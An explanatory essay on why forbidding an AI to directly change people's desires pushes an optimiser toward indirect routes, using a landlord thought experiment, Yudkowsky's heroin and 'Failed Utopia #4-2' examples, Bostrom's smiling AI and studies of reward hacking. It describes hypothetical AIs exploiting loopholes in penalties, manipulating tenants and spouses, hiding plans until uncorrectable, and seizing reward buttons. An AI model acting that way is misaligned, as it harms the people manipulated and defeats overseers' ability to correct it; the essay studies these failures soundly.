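# Why forbidding an AI to rewrite human desires invites it to change them indirectly

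## What would it mean to forbid an AI to change what people want?

In AI safety, preference modification means an AI system changing what people want, whether or not anyone intended the change. The worry arises with systems designed to satisfy people, because a person whose wants have changed may be easier to satisfy. To prevent this, a designer may forbid the system to change people's desires. What the prohibition covers depends on what counts as changing a desire. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about that for some years, mostly with brain implants and drugs in mind.

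The worry is about AIs that are optimisers, which search for the course of action that scores highest on a measure of success set by their designer. Suppose a landlord has such an AI run a large block of flats, and its goal is to maximise the average rating, from 1 to 10, that tenants give each month for how satisfied they are with living there. Many tenants hate the noise from the courtyard. The AI can raise the score by fitting thicker windows, or it can raise it just as much, perhaps for less money, by getting the tenants to stop minding the noise. Nothing in the goal favours the windows. The AI could choose the second option without any ill will, simply because it found that option and estimated that it was cheaper.

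Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post to show someone next, are already in roughly this position. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, and that it can predict people better by making them more predictable. They take both points from earlier theoretical and simulation work, which identifies what would help a recommender meet its objective but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

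A preference is what a person wants or values, as distinct from what they do on one occasion. An AI can usually observe only what people do or say. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and other researchers ask people what they prefer. Both methods can mislead. A tenant who keeps the window shut may hate the noise or may just feel the cold, and a tenant who answers "9" when asked for a rating may want to please the landlord. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that observation cannot determine both how rational an agent is and what it prefers without some added assumption about values.

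### Why designers want the prohibition

The landlord cared about the satisfaction score as a measure of how well the building suited its tenants. Once the AI can change the tenants' standards, a rise from 6 to 8 may mean better windows or less demanding tenants, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. In the extreme case, the highest-scoring building is one whose tenants would be satisfied with anything. Ashton and Franklin describe the same ambiguity in recommender systems, where the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

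The other reason concerns the tenants themselves, who may have a complaint even if they are contented. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2024) imagines a gloomy man called Lucien who refuses to see a counsellor. While Lucien sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and runs a small current through the mood centres of his brain. Lucien feels much better for a week, with no side effects. Douglas thinks the housemate has plainly wronged Lucien.

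Explaining why this wronged Lucien is harder than it looks. He did not consent, but people often change each other's moods without consent, for instance by complimenting a stranger's outfit, and wrong no one by it. The missing consent therefore matters only because some deeper right was at stake. After eliminating several alternatives, Douglas concludes that this is a right against interference with the mind itself, though other considerations can outweigh it. The argument relies on intuitions about cases, as the paper's title indicates, and will not persuade a reader who thinks the housemate did Lucien a favour.

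Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, compare a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a sad customer's coffee with one who slips an asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, yet the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way. But Douglas and Forsberg also caution that one can think governments should keep out of people's minds without believing in any special right, simply because their meddling usually does more harm than good. A designer could base a prohibition on either the right or the harm, but the resulting rules would differ. A rule against harm would allow an AI to make its tenants harmlessly cheerful, which is very close to the case the designer feared.

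### Direct and indirect ways into a mind

Attempts to distinguish direct from indirect interventions usually start from a definition that the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed in 2014, which Ligthart (2025) quotes in full in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. Direct interventions are "stimuli reaching the brain by other routes than sensual perception", and chemistry or physics mostly explains their effects. Indirect interventions, which include all conscious communication, are things the person sees, hears, smells or feels. Psychological mechanisms process them, even if the person never consciously notices them.

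Direct preference modification means changing what a person wants by acting on the brain or mind itself, bypassing the person's experience and judgement. An indirect route changes a person's wants, or removes the need to change them, by altering the person's relationships, information, incentives or options. The distinction depends on the method, not the result. Any lasting change of mind presumably comes with some change in the brain, so a brain scan that showed a difference would not reveal which route was used.

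People who give the distinction moral weight usually argue that we have more control over indirect influences than direct ones. A tenant who hears an argument can question it before it shapes what he wants. He has less chance to do so with a message too brief to notice, and hardly any with a current through the brain. Ligthart also reports that Neil Levy and Jesper Ryberg disagree. Levy argues that indirect influences often bypass a person's psychological capacities too, and that they cause far more injustice and harm overall than direct ones. Ryberg, drawing on Daniel Kahneman's psychology, thinks people can sometimes control indirect influences but quite often cannot.

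Five things the AI might do about a tenant who hates noise show where the definition is firm and where it gives way.

A brain implant that reduces his irritation at sound is direct. So is a drug in the building's water that has the same effect. Even if he tastes the water, the taste plays no part in what the drug does. These are the clear cases, and they resemble the first two of the examples from Bublitz and Merkel that Douglas and Forsberg list: an implanted electrode that covertly modulates brain activity, a restaurant that spikes its drinks with an appetite enhancer, and an online store that uses subliminal imagery.

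The online store is the difficult example, and it bears on the third case, an advertisement. Suppose the AI runs short films in the lift about the pleasures of a lively courtyard. The films are all indirect, because they work through the tenant's eyes. A film that truthfully explains that the Tuesday noise is a children's choir gives him a reason he can weigh, but one that flashes pleasant images too fast to notice does not. Bublitz and Merkel counted subliminal imagery as a mental interference although their own definition makes it indirect, so even they did not rely on directness alone to separate wrongful influence from acceptable influence. Subliminal imagery also fits only half of the phrase "experience and judgement", because it reaches the senses but bypasses judgement.

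Most advertising is harder to classify than either film. Douglas describes a range that runs from electrical stimulation that makes someone believe rain is coming to truthfully passing on the forecast. In between he finds an "expansive grey area" of deception, threats, rhetoric, framing and suggestive association. Widening the prohibition to cover everything that bypasses reasoning would settle some of these cases. In another of his examples, the housemate plays the sleeping Lucien a buzzing sound that Lucien associates with good news, which lightens his dreams. This looks like interference even though it works by a mental association, and the wider prohibition would cover it. But it would also cover wearing perfume on a date, which works without engaging anyone's reason and which hardly anybody wants to forbid.

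In the fourth case, the AI fills the flats around the tenant with people who love the courtyard, and after a year in their company he rather likes it too. This is clearly indirect, since only ordinary company influenced him, but it is much less clear whether it is objectionable. Every way of letting flats gives people neighbours, so the claim that the AI changed him needs a baseline, a course of events to compare with what happened. Douglas argues in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* (2018) that brain interventions seem no more objectionable, as interference with the mind, than certain environmental influences that many people regard as innocuous. That could equally be a reason to worry less about brain interventions or to worry more about who chooses the neighbours.

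In the last case, the tenant is offered money off the rent for each evening he spends in the courtyard. The offer is made openly and he can turn it down. It is unclear whether this changes his wants, since he may still dislike noise, at least at first, but want the money more. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, so people often do something before they like it, and doing it helps them come to like it. The form of the reward also matters. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that conditioning can infringe the right against mental interference, and gives the example of loot boxes, the randomised prizes in some computer games.

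That book replaces the test of directness with a test of whether the process that alters a mental state is insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* similarly treats the right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. Under a test like this, the flashed images and the prize-draw version of the rent discount would probably be forbidden along with the implant and the drug, while the film about the choir and the plain discount would still be permitted. The neighbours' influence is still hard to classify, because some of it is argument and some is imitation, and the tenant himself may not know which changed him.

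### Integrity, content and control

Much of the difficulty comes from running together three things that a prohibition might protect.

A rule against changing what people want could be meant to protect the integrity of the mind. In the narrow sense, a mind keeps its integrity as long as nobody acts on it by bypassing the person's senses. Some writers would limit the legal right to roughly this. Ligthart discusses a proposal by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno under which a violation must involve direct manipulation of neural signalling, lack consent and cause harm. Ligthart rejects it, partly because European human rights law already treats some threats and defamation as infringing mental integrity, and partly because the harm condition could allow secret brain stimulation that made people happier. Ligthart prefers a much broader right against significant interference by any route. A designer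 who writes "integrity" into a rule has to specify which sense is meant.

There is also the content of the person's wants, which in the tenant's case is quiet. Content can change without tampering, as when he takes up the trumpet and finds he no longer minds other people's noise. Tampering can also leave it unchanged, as in one of Douglas's variants, where the housemate's current brightens only dreams that Lucien never remembers. Lucien's values and desires don't change at all, but Douglas still thinks the housemate wrongs him, at least mildly.

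Control is the person's own say over whether and how his wants change. Control and integrity can vary independently. Douglas imagines that a brain tumour causes Lucien's gloom and fixes its level, so he has no power over it. The housemate's current then takes no control away from him, but it still wrongs him. By contrast, a patient who asks a surgeon for an implant to treat depression lets someone act directly on her brain while keeping her say throughout. A flat ban on direct modification would also prevent her from getting the implant.

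Nobody has full control of this kind. In *Thinking What We Want*, Dore-Horgan and Douglas (2026) note that thoughts arise unchosen and that willpower alone often cannot change them, and they argue for a moral right to acquire more control than people now have. Bublitz and Merkel's right also allowed for this. *The various faces of vulnerability* explains that it combined freedom from significant interference with freedom to determine one's own mental features. Later writers on AI often approach control through meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

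Set against these three, the five cases look like this, assuming that the tenant has agreed to none of them in advance:

| What the AI does | Integrity (narrow sense) | Content of his wants | His control over the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | Breached | Changed | Lost |
| Drug in the water | Breached | Changed | Lost |
| Advertisement | Intact | Changed if it works | Mostly kept with a truthful film, mostly lost with flashed images |
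| Change of neighbours | Intact | Probably changed, slowly | Partly lost: he can argue with them but did not choose them |
| Cash reward | Intact | Unchanged at first, perhaps changed by habit | Mostly kept if the offer is open and he can afford to refuse |

If a designer tells the AI not to touch people's minds, the most natural reading of that rule protects the first column, the integrity of people's minds, and forbids the first two rows. But the goal is still the monthly score, and a tenant who has stopped minding the noise still raises it, so the strategies in the remaining rows work as well as they did before. The AI has reason to move to its nearest unblocked strategy, the permitted course of action most like the forbidden one. Read this way, the rule doesn't protect the content of people's wants or their control over how those wants change.

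## Why does blocking one route send an optimiser to a similar one?

The landlord's AI picks the action it expects to raise the satisfaction score most. If the landlord forbids that action, the AI picks the best remaining one, which usually works in much the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI has found five things it could do about a building full of dissatisfied tenants, and has estimated how satisfied each one would leave them on a scale from 0 to 100.

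| Course of action | Score (invented) | Points lost by moving to the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tenants' desires | 100 | 4 |
| Re-partner them, so that they live with people who love the building | 96 | 6 |
| Filter what they hear about the building and about other places to live | 90 | 5 |
| Pay them into new habits | 85 | 45 |
| Ordinary help, such as repairs and thicker windows | 40 | |

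The landlord learns of the AI's plan to rewrite desires and forbids it. The AI switches to re-partnering, which lowers its score by 4 points. When she forbids that too, it starts to filter what tenants hear, and its score falls by another 6. A third ban lowers it by 5 more. She has now ruled out three plans that alarmed her, but the AI has lost 15 points out of 100 and no windows have been fitted. The fourth ban is the first to make a large difference.

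The gaps between these scores are invented, but there is reason to expect small ones near the top. Rewriting desires scores 100 because it leaves tenants wanting what they already have. The next three options achieve most of that by other means, so they keep most of the points, whereas thicker windows, which score 40, work differently. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues more generally in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the AI attempted the bad behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too.

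The AI ranks its options by points, and similar plans earn points for similar reasons. Its next choice therefore resembles the forbidden plan, even though the AI isn't looking for a resemblance. The "nearest" plan is near in whatever earns the points, so it can look quite different from the outside. For example, finding a tenant a new girlfriend looks little like brain surgery, but both can earn points by changing what the tenant wants.

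A landlord might subtract points for rewriting desires instead of banning it. A penalty of 3 lowers its score from 100 to 97, which still beats the 96 for re-partnering the tenants, so the AI still rewrites their desires. Any penalty above 4 works exactly as a ban would, and the AI re-partners the tenants whether the penalty is 5 points or 1,000. To get her windows through penalties alone, the landlord would need to think of all four other routes and penalise rewriting by more than 60 points, re-partnering by more than 56, filtering by more than 50 and payments by more than 45.

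Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models inside simulated regulations and multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20. The higher penalties delayed the first loophole, but the models still found most of the known ones.

Now suppose the landlord has banned all four, and for a year the AI does nothing but repairs. Then it gets an upgrade and finds a sixth option, which is to let the complainers' leases run out and advertise the flats to people who are easy to please. That scores 94. It changes no tenant's desires, so no ban on changing them applies. The four bans had seemed sufficient only because the AI had found just five options. A penalty of 50, more than ten times what it took to stop the rewriting of desires, is no longer enough, since 94 minus 50 is 44 and repairs still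 score 40. A small penalty can move the AI from one bad option to another that scores nearly as well, but getting it back to ordinary help takes a penalty larger than the difference in score between the bad option and ordinary help.

### From heroin to advertising

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked through a longer version in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia. He imagines programmers who succeed in giving an AI the goal of human happiness, understood as a score over the states of human brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and its understanding of the world grows until the options it can conceive of include giving people heroin. They notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from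 any event that counts as the AI administering heroin to humans. The story then continues like this:

| What the AI plans next | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people cocaine | Cocaine, marijuana and other prohibited drugs, listed by name |
| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system that administers heroin | Machines in general forcibly administering heroin |
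| Pay humans to administer it | Anyone, human or AI, giving people happiness-producing drugs without their consent |
| Run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies | Nothing: the AI is now too capable for anyone to edit it against its will |

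The programmers are acting sensibly, since each new penalty is more general than the last and does stop the plan they had in mind. But a more general ban catches more things that people want to keep, so it needs exceptions, and each exception adds a loophole that a search can find. For example, when the programmers penalise all non-consensual drugging, they have to add an exception, or the AI would try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

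With the advertising campaign, the AI switches from acting on people's bodies to acting on what they want. Nobody asked it to change anyone's desires, and its goal doesn't mention them. It changes them indirectly because the penalties have made consent necessary, and advertising is a way to get it. After persuasion is penalised, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and a tester who arrived then would find nothing wrong.

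Yudkowsky gives the programmers in his story two advantages. They see each bad plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them change its goal until the last step. He concedes that things might turn out all right if both advantages lasted indefinitely, with the AI checking every novel plan with its users and hiding nothing, but he would not want to rely on that.

He also states the pattern in symbols. Call the AI's goal in round i Uᵢ, and let Xᵢ be the best attainable result under that goal, which people find undesirable. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it and add this to the goal:

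Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Under the new goal, Uᵢ₊₁, the AI settles on an acceptable result, which Yudkowsky writes as Xᵢ*. When its range of options then widens, the best result under the same goal becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ and differs by about as much as it must to fall outside Pᵢ. People then write Pᵢ₊₁, and the process repeats.

After n rounds, the goal is U₁ + P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ, where U₁ is the unaltered original goal and each P is a penalty. If no penalty covers a course of action, every P is zero and the action keeps the score U₁ gave it at the start. This is true however many penalties are added. In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", the AI's maker took 107 precautions, and a 108th would not have changed the score of any action it didn't cover.

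### When a ban does hold

Yudkowsky expects a ban to fail in this way when three conditions hold, and each of them can be absent.

One reason is that the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search with the same effect. Suppose it searches for whatever leads to happiness, and both heroin and cocaine do. If someone rules out heroin, the search will still find cocaine. A program that worked through a fixed list of chores wouldn't look for a substitute if someone deleted one.

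Another is that the search takes place in a rich domain. The entry *rich domain* defines this relative to human intelligence: there are too many possibilities, and they are too irregular, for us to find all the best strategies, and we don't know enough about how the domain works to rule out some event or some way of reaching a goal. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on paper is not rich. Suppose a player's goal penalises taking the centre square. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two, so anyone can check that no other square lies on as many. The player may take a corner instead, but we can see that the ban has removed what it was meant to remove.

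That certainty holds only in the abstract game. *Rich domain* calls real-world noughts and crosses richer than abstract chess or Go, because two people at a table can do far more than mark squares. A rule about which squares a piece may occupy would not prevent the ways of winning a real chess game listed in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*: annoying the opponent, bribing him with sweets, drugging him, moving pieces while he looks away, or paying the referee.

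Giving an AI only a few permitted actions does not necessarily make the domain small. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner considers a digital mouse in a maze that has three actions and can chain them up to ten times, and counts well over 500 combinations. Counted as ordered sequences, there are 88,572. A computer could check every one if somebody had written down everything each sequence would do in the maze. Nobody can write that down for a block of flats. The landlord could limit her AI to sending messages and setting rents and still have no idea what a year of well-chosen messages would do to her tenants.

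The remaining condition is that nobody has given the AI a complete statement of what they value. A chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, even though chess players often cannot recognise the best move. Its makers don't have to keep forbidding particular moves, because they want any move that leads to checkmate. If the satisfaction score were exactly what the landlord cared about, she would have no reason to object to rewriting desires. Yudkowsky adds a chess case that does resemble the heroin story, in which a primitive program keeps throwing its queen onto the right-hand edge of the board because of some oddity in its evaluation. If that were banned, the program might throw its queen onto the left-hand edge instead.

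Telling the AI to produce happiness, but not in any weird or worthless way, as people often suggest, wouldn't work. Yudkowsky argues that the phrase is short only because a human listener fills in the rest. "Poisonous" is one word, but no short chemical description covers all the molecules it refers to, and "worthless" is even harder to specify. If the programmers could put everything they mean by "worthless" into the AI's goal, they would have solved the whole problem and wouldn't need the penalties. If they can put in only part of it, the AI can still produce happiness in the worthless ways they left out.

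The argument is sound, but it leaves out the value of partial success. A concept that left out one case in a million would be far better than the programmers' list of drugs. How much better depends on how hard the AI searches, since a strong enough search may well find an omitted case.

### Making people smile

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described much the same failure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The legal philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's example in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI instead paralyses everybody's facial muscles in a permanent smile, because that is more efficient. If the programmers foresee this and ask for smiles "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls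 those muscles. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

The word "directly" fails here, as it does in a ban on directly changing desires, because it excludes only one link in a chain of causes. The AI produces the same result by acting on the link before it. To produce smiles, it acts on the brain instead of the face. If a rule protects the brain, the AI acts on the people, news and rewards that influence the brain. The last step in Bostrom's sequence is a little different, because the programmers replace the goal instead of restricting it, and the new goal has a bad optimum of its own.

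Bostrom also explains why such an AI could look safe for years. In an extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it becomes more able, it serves the sponsor better, until it is intelligent enough to think of the electrodes. It may then keep the idea to itself until no one can stop it. That would break the loop of patches, because programmers cannot penalise a plan they never see.

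Bostrom argues that an AI this clever might know perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant raised a good objection. He proposed the instruction to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If an AI cannot understand the second half of that instruction, he argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". This counts against any account in which the AI understands the goal well but the restriction poorly. It does not help a designer who has made the AI pursue only the first half. The landlord's AI might be able to explain very well why tenants should keep their own desires, but its goal would still be the average rating.

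Wolf-Brenner complains instead that Bostrom's programmers never said what they wanted. They did not define a smile, or say whether to maximise the number of smiles, their length or their intensity, or whose smiles counted. A vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet cannot blame the cook for serving ham. That seems a fair point about blame, but it does not reduce the danger. Wolf-Brenner's more useful point is that an unforeseen solution may still be welcome. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, won admiration for a move that its makers had not expected. The landlord bought an optimiser to find things she had not thought of, and a rule against all such things would defeat that purpose.

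### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Armstrong proposed that the AI should work out what a series of bans has in common. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner then adds patches for blue vases, red ones and even black ones with cloisonné enamel. It would be better for the robot to take the first few patches as examples and conclude that it should not break vases. It already has to generalise a little, since even the patch about white vases must apply in every room and every kind of light.

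The ambitious version starts from a more varied set of patches: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey a human who is drunk. Armstrong hoped an AI might work out from these that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any set of patches could be rich enough for that, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the human who writes them.

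Readers of the post disagreed about how hard this is. One pointed out that a child scolded by his grandfather for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break vases of other colours, and asked why an AI of human ability would do any worse. Another argued that neural networks tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists the forbidden colours. A third replied that this helps only when the simplest rule is the right one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and an AI that learned this would try to take control of the button.

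A ban on changing desires looks like one of the harder cases. Suppose the landlord's patches so far rule out brain implants, drugs in the water and electrical currents during sleep. Two rules fit all three examples: "do not act on the brain except through the senses" and "do not bring about desires that people would object to having". The first is simpler and easier to check, but an AI that learned it would still be free to change desires by re-partnering, filtering and paying. To exclude the first rule, the landlord would have to supply examples of objectionable influence that does go through the senses, and be able to tell them from ordinary life.

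Armstrong later commented under his post that he no longer really agreed with it, without saying which parts. He continued to work on the broader question. The 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* covers his later work on how to extend an AI's concepts sensibly to situations unlike those in which it learned them, including when that is possible and whether there is only one way to do it.

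### Listing what is permitted

Yudkowsky recommends instead that an AI work within a set of strategies people have approved, rather than choose from every conceivable strategy except the forbidden ones. A list of prohibitions allows any newly invented strategy until somebody objects, so the AI's options grow as it becomes more capable. If approval is required first, new strategies become available only when people approve them.

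Nobody can list every permitted act, so the AI has to generalise here too, but narrowly. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes -1 and astronomically large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. The AI should look for a simple rule that admits as little as possible beyond the examples. A planner built on the same principle prefers familiar methods, and it can refer any unusual step to a person before acting.

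Yudkowsky acknowledges that this approach has limits. An AI of this kind with the goal of producing smiles would probably not cover the planet in microscopic smiling faces, because those are unlike any smile in its examples. It might still hand out heroin, a drug people already take. He warns that if safety depends on the boundary between normal and abnormal plans, a powerful search will also look for loopholes in that boundary.

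This weakness is serious for indirect routes. Landlords already hold summer parties where tenants meet each other, send newsletters that leave things out and offer discounts for good behaviour. If the landlord gives her AI these as approved examples, she has approved small versions of re-partnering, filtering and paying. In a plan of several thousand well-aimed introductions, no single step looks unusual, so the AI doesn't send any step to her for checking. A list of permitted methods works much better against brain implants, because no landlord has ever used them.

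### Whether anyone would build such a thing

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the Arbital page, found the concern sensible but drew a broader conclusion from it. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looks "totally doomed". If people can't explicitly define what they care about, he thought, they have to build something that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined quantity. He saw the heroin story as one more argument against a whole family of designs, and wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

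Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced AIs will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would. He supposed Christiano would point to approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would approve of most, but he was prepared to bet that these would also turn out to be maximising something once somebody specified how they worked.

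Christiano's reply does not show that the landlord's ban would work. If he is right, she should not be trying to repair this AI by adding rules. His forecast about what people would build has held up only in part. Developers do not give machines a written formula for happiness, but they do train models to score well on ratings from people or other models. When they find a bad behaviour that scores well, they often penalise it and carry on training. The target quantity is learned instead of written, but training still pushes the model towards whatever raises it.

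Two of Yudkowsky's conditions clearly hold for these systems. A chatbot that talks to millions of people works in a rich domain, and nobody has given it a complete statement of human values. Its training text has, however, given it a much better model of what people mean by "poisonous" than Yudkowsky's imaginary AI had.

It is less clear whether current models choose actions by their consequences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes between attempts. On an artificial task in which language models learned to imitate an optimiser, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If its best option were blocked, such a model would not reliably move to the second best. It might choose the fourth or do something unrelated. But variance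 also fell as models grew, and an artificial task is weak evidence about a model that manages a building.

The search can also happen outside the model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making high-scoring outputs more likely, is itself a search guided by consequences, and it can move a model from a penalised behaviour to a similar one without the model planning anything. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, models trained this way rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed. Three methods that searched for strategies without changing the model found between 43 and 54 per cent. A person can also do the searching, as when a landlord asks an ordinary chatbot for a hundred plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

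## How does the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" keep its rule and still remake human love?

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", published in January 2009, an AI obeys a ban on tampering with minds but still separates every husband from his wife. It wants to make people happy and expects that its plan will work.

Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell where everything falls too slowly. His body is younger, a fingertip he once lost to a knife has grown back, and his wedding ring is missing. A woman crying in the corner is more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, including his wife, and she tells him that he is no longer married. Then a withered figure appears and explains that it is an AI. It has moved all the men to Mars and all the women, including Stephen's wife Helen and their daughter Lisa, to a distant world of their own. It has also made new partners for everyone,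 and it calls the men's verthandi. The crying woman, who is five minutes old, is Stephen's.

### One wish and 107 precautions

The AI tells its own history as a fable. A man who was almost wise found a lamp holding an infant genie, and decided to raise the genie before asking it for anything. He planned a single wish, for people to be happy, because he thought it contained every other wish. He taught the genie with stories of people who had found happiness, in which hard work and love did more good than unearned wealth. The young genie asked innocently about other methods, such as drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged by someone else.

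Those questions alarmed him, and he gave it 107 precautions to follow while making people happy. The fable names three: the AI must never want to lie, to arrange lives like flowers or, above all, to tamper with people's minds and personalities.

The man who made the AI did better than the programmers in Yudkowsky's heroin example, because he wrote his rules before anything went wrong and banned tampering with minds in general instead of banning drugs one at a time. He also built the rules into what the AI wants, and it tells Stephen that it doesn't struggle against its chains. But it also wants people to be as happy as possible, and within about three hours it has grown powerful enough to refit two worlds.

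### Changing the world to fit the desire

According to the AI, love disappoints people because what men want from women is too far from what women are like, and vice versa. The AI cannot reconcile the two "without touching your minds", which it will not want to do. But an AI can close the gap between what a person wants and what he has by changing either one, and the precaution rules out only changes to what he wants.

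In symbols, suppose that a person's happiness in love, H, depends on how well his desires, D, fit the partner he lives with, P:

H = fit(D, P)

An AI that may not alter Stephen's desires can still look for a partner who satisfies them better. This is hard to do among existing people because they have desires too, and a woman who suits Stephen perfectly may not find that he suits her. So the AI makes a new woman. It can design both what she is like and what she wants, so that she and Stephen suit each other.

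The AI does write desires on an enormous scale, but it writes them into new people it creates. The woman in the cell insists that she is conscious and has feelings. If she is right, the AI has designed billions of minds to order. Its maker told it not to tamper with human minds, but a mind made from scratch has no earlier state to tamper with.

The AI treats food in the same way. Stephen enjoys cake, but his body needs other things, and people usually deal with that conflict by trying to want less cake. The AI leaves his tastes alone and changes his body's needs, so that he will thrive on cake and biscuits. Few people would object, which suggests that the substitution is not wrong in itself. But Stephen is attached to Helen in a way that nobody is attached to needing vegetables. He wants her, not whoever best fits a description, and the AI treats his love as a specification that another woman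 could meet more fully.

### Where desires change after all

The AI's argument explains why it made new partners better than it explains why it moved spouses so far apart. If Stephen would be so much happier with the verthandi, the AI could have introduced them on Earth and let him choose, but he would have refused. Before he knows what has happened, he warns the woman in the cell not to think of him as a love interest, because he is happily married. The AI acknowledges that he would not willingly break his promises to Helen, and says this is why it is breaking the marriage without asking him.

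An AI free to edit minds could have weakened Stephen's attachment to his wife, Helen. This one is forbidden to change that attachment, so it puts her out of his reach. Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, but it seems the best explanation of the separate worlds.

The AI then relies on time. Early in the conversation it tells Stephen that he will not see Helen or Lisa for a long while, and that matters between them "will have changed" by then. When he insists on staying true to his marriage, it adds that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades before he can travel to her. The men have no industry or fast transport, so they must rebuild science and technology themselves. This fits what the AI learned from its maker's stories, that hard work makes people happy. The rebuilding also keeps the couples apart until many of them no longer want to reunite.

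The AI influences Helen only indirectly, through her husband's absence, a partner made to suit her and a great many years. The change in her would still be an induced preference shift, which is the part of a change in someone's preferences that the AI's conduct causes. The AI might answer that it doesn't want her to stop loving Stephen and only predicts that she will. That answer could be correct, because its maker phrased the precautions as limits on what it wants.

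The same process has already started on Stephen. He cannot quite panic while the woman is watching him. Her half-smile attracts him so strongly that he looks away at the wall, and he begins to distrust his impulse to be gallant. One reader suggested that even her distress might serve the plan, because a man in his position would find a calm companion creepy and a frightened one easier to like. The AI also looks like a villain, tells him that it is evil and invites him to blame it, and hating the AI would give him less reason to hate her.

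Readers disagreed about whether this amounts to changing desires. One thought the AI had modified people's desires wholesale, and that doing so by proxy made no difference. Another thought it had altered no values, because Stephen already valued both fidelity and the pursuit of someone to love. In this reader's view, the AI built a situation in which the pursuit would win out, even though he ranked fidelity higher.

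The disagreement matters to anyone drafting a rule. A ban that extended to indirect changes would have covered the AI's actions if it changed desires by proxy, but not if it only set one existing desire against another. The second account fits the first few weeks fairly well, because Stephen could always have responded to a beautiful woman in tears. It fits the later decades much less well, because a wife who would once have crossed the solar system to find her husband, and no longer cares to, has changed what she wants.

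One reader was most horrified that the men and women would eventually be free to reunite and wouldn't choose to. He doubted that anyone could stay miserable on purpose for twenty years, even to protect what they cared about most.

"Failed Utopia #4-2" gives a coherent example of an AI that sincerely follows a rule against tampering with minds and still interferes with people's loves. One such example is enough to show that following the rule doesn't logically guarantee that the AI will leave those loves alone, though many people assume it does. The story isn't evidence about real couples, because Yudkowsky decided both that Helen will be unfaithful and that the AI's forecasts would be reliable. Fiction is also poor evidence of how often a real system would find such a gap, since the author chooses which gap to leave open and makes sure that the AI finds it.

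### The other gaps in the list

The precaution about honesty has a similar loophole. The AI doesn't tell Stephen that it is an artificial intelligence until the woman has done so. It explains that he knows nothing about artificial intelligence but thinks he does, so nearly everything he thinks after hearing the term will be wrong, and that its programming forbids it to put people in that position. But the woman used the term, and the AI hadn't chosen for her to say it.

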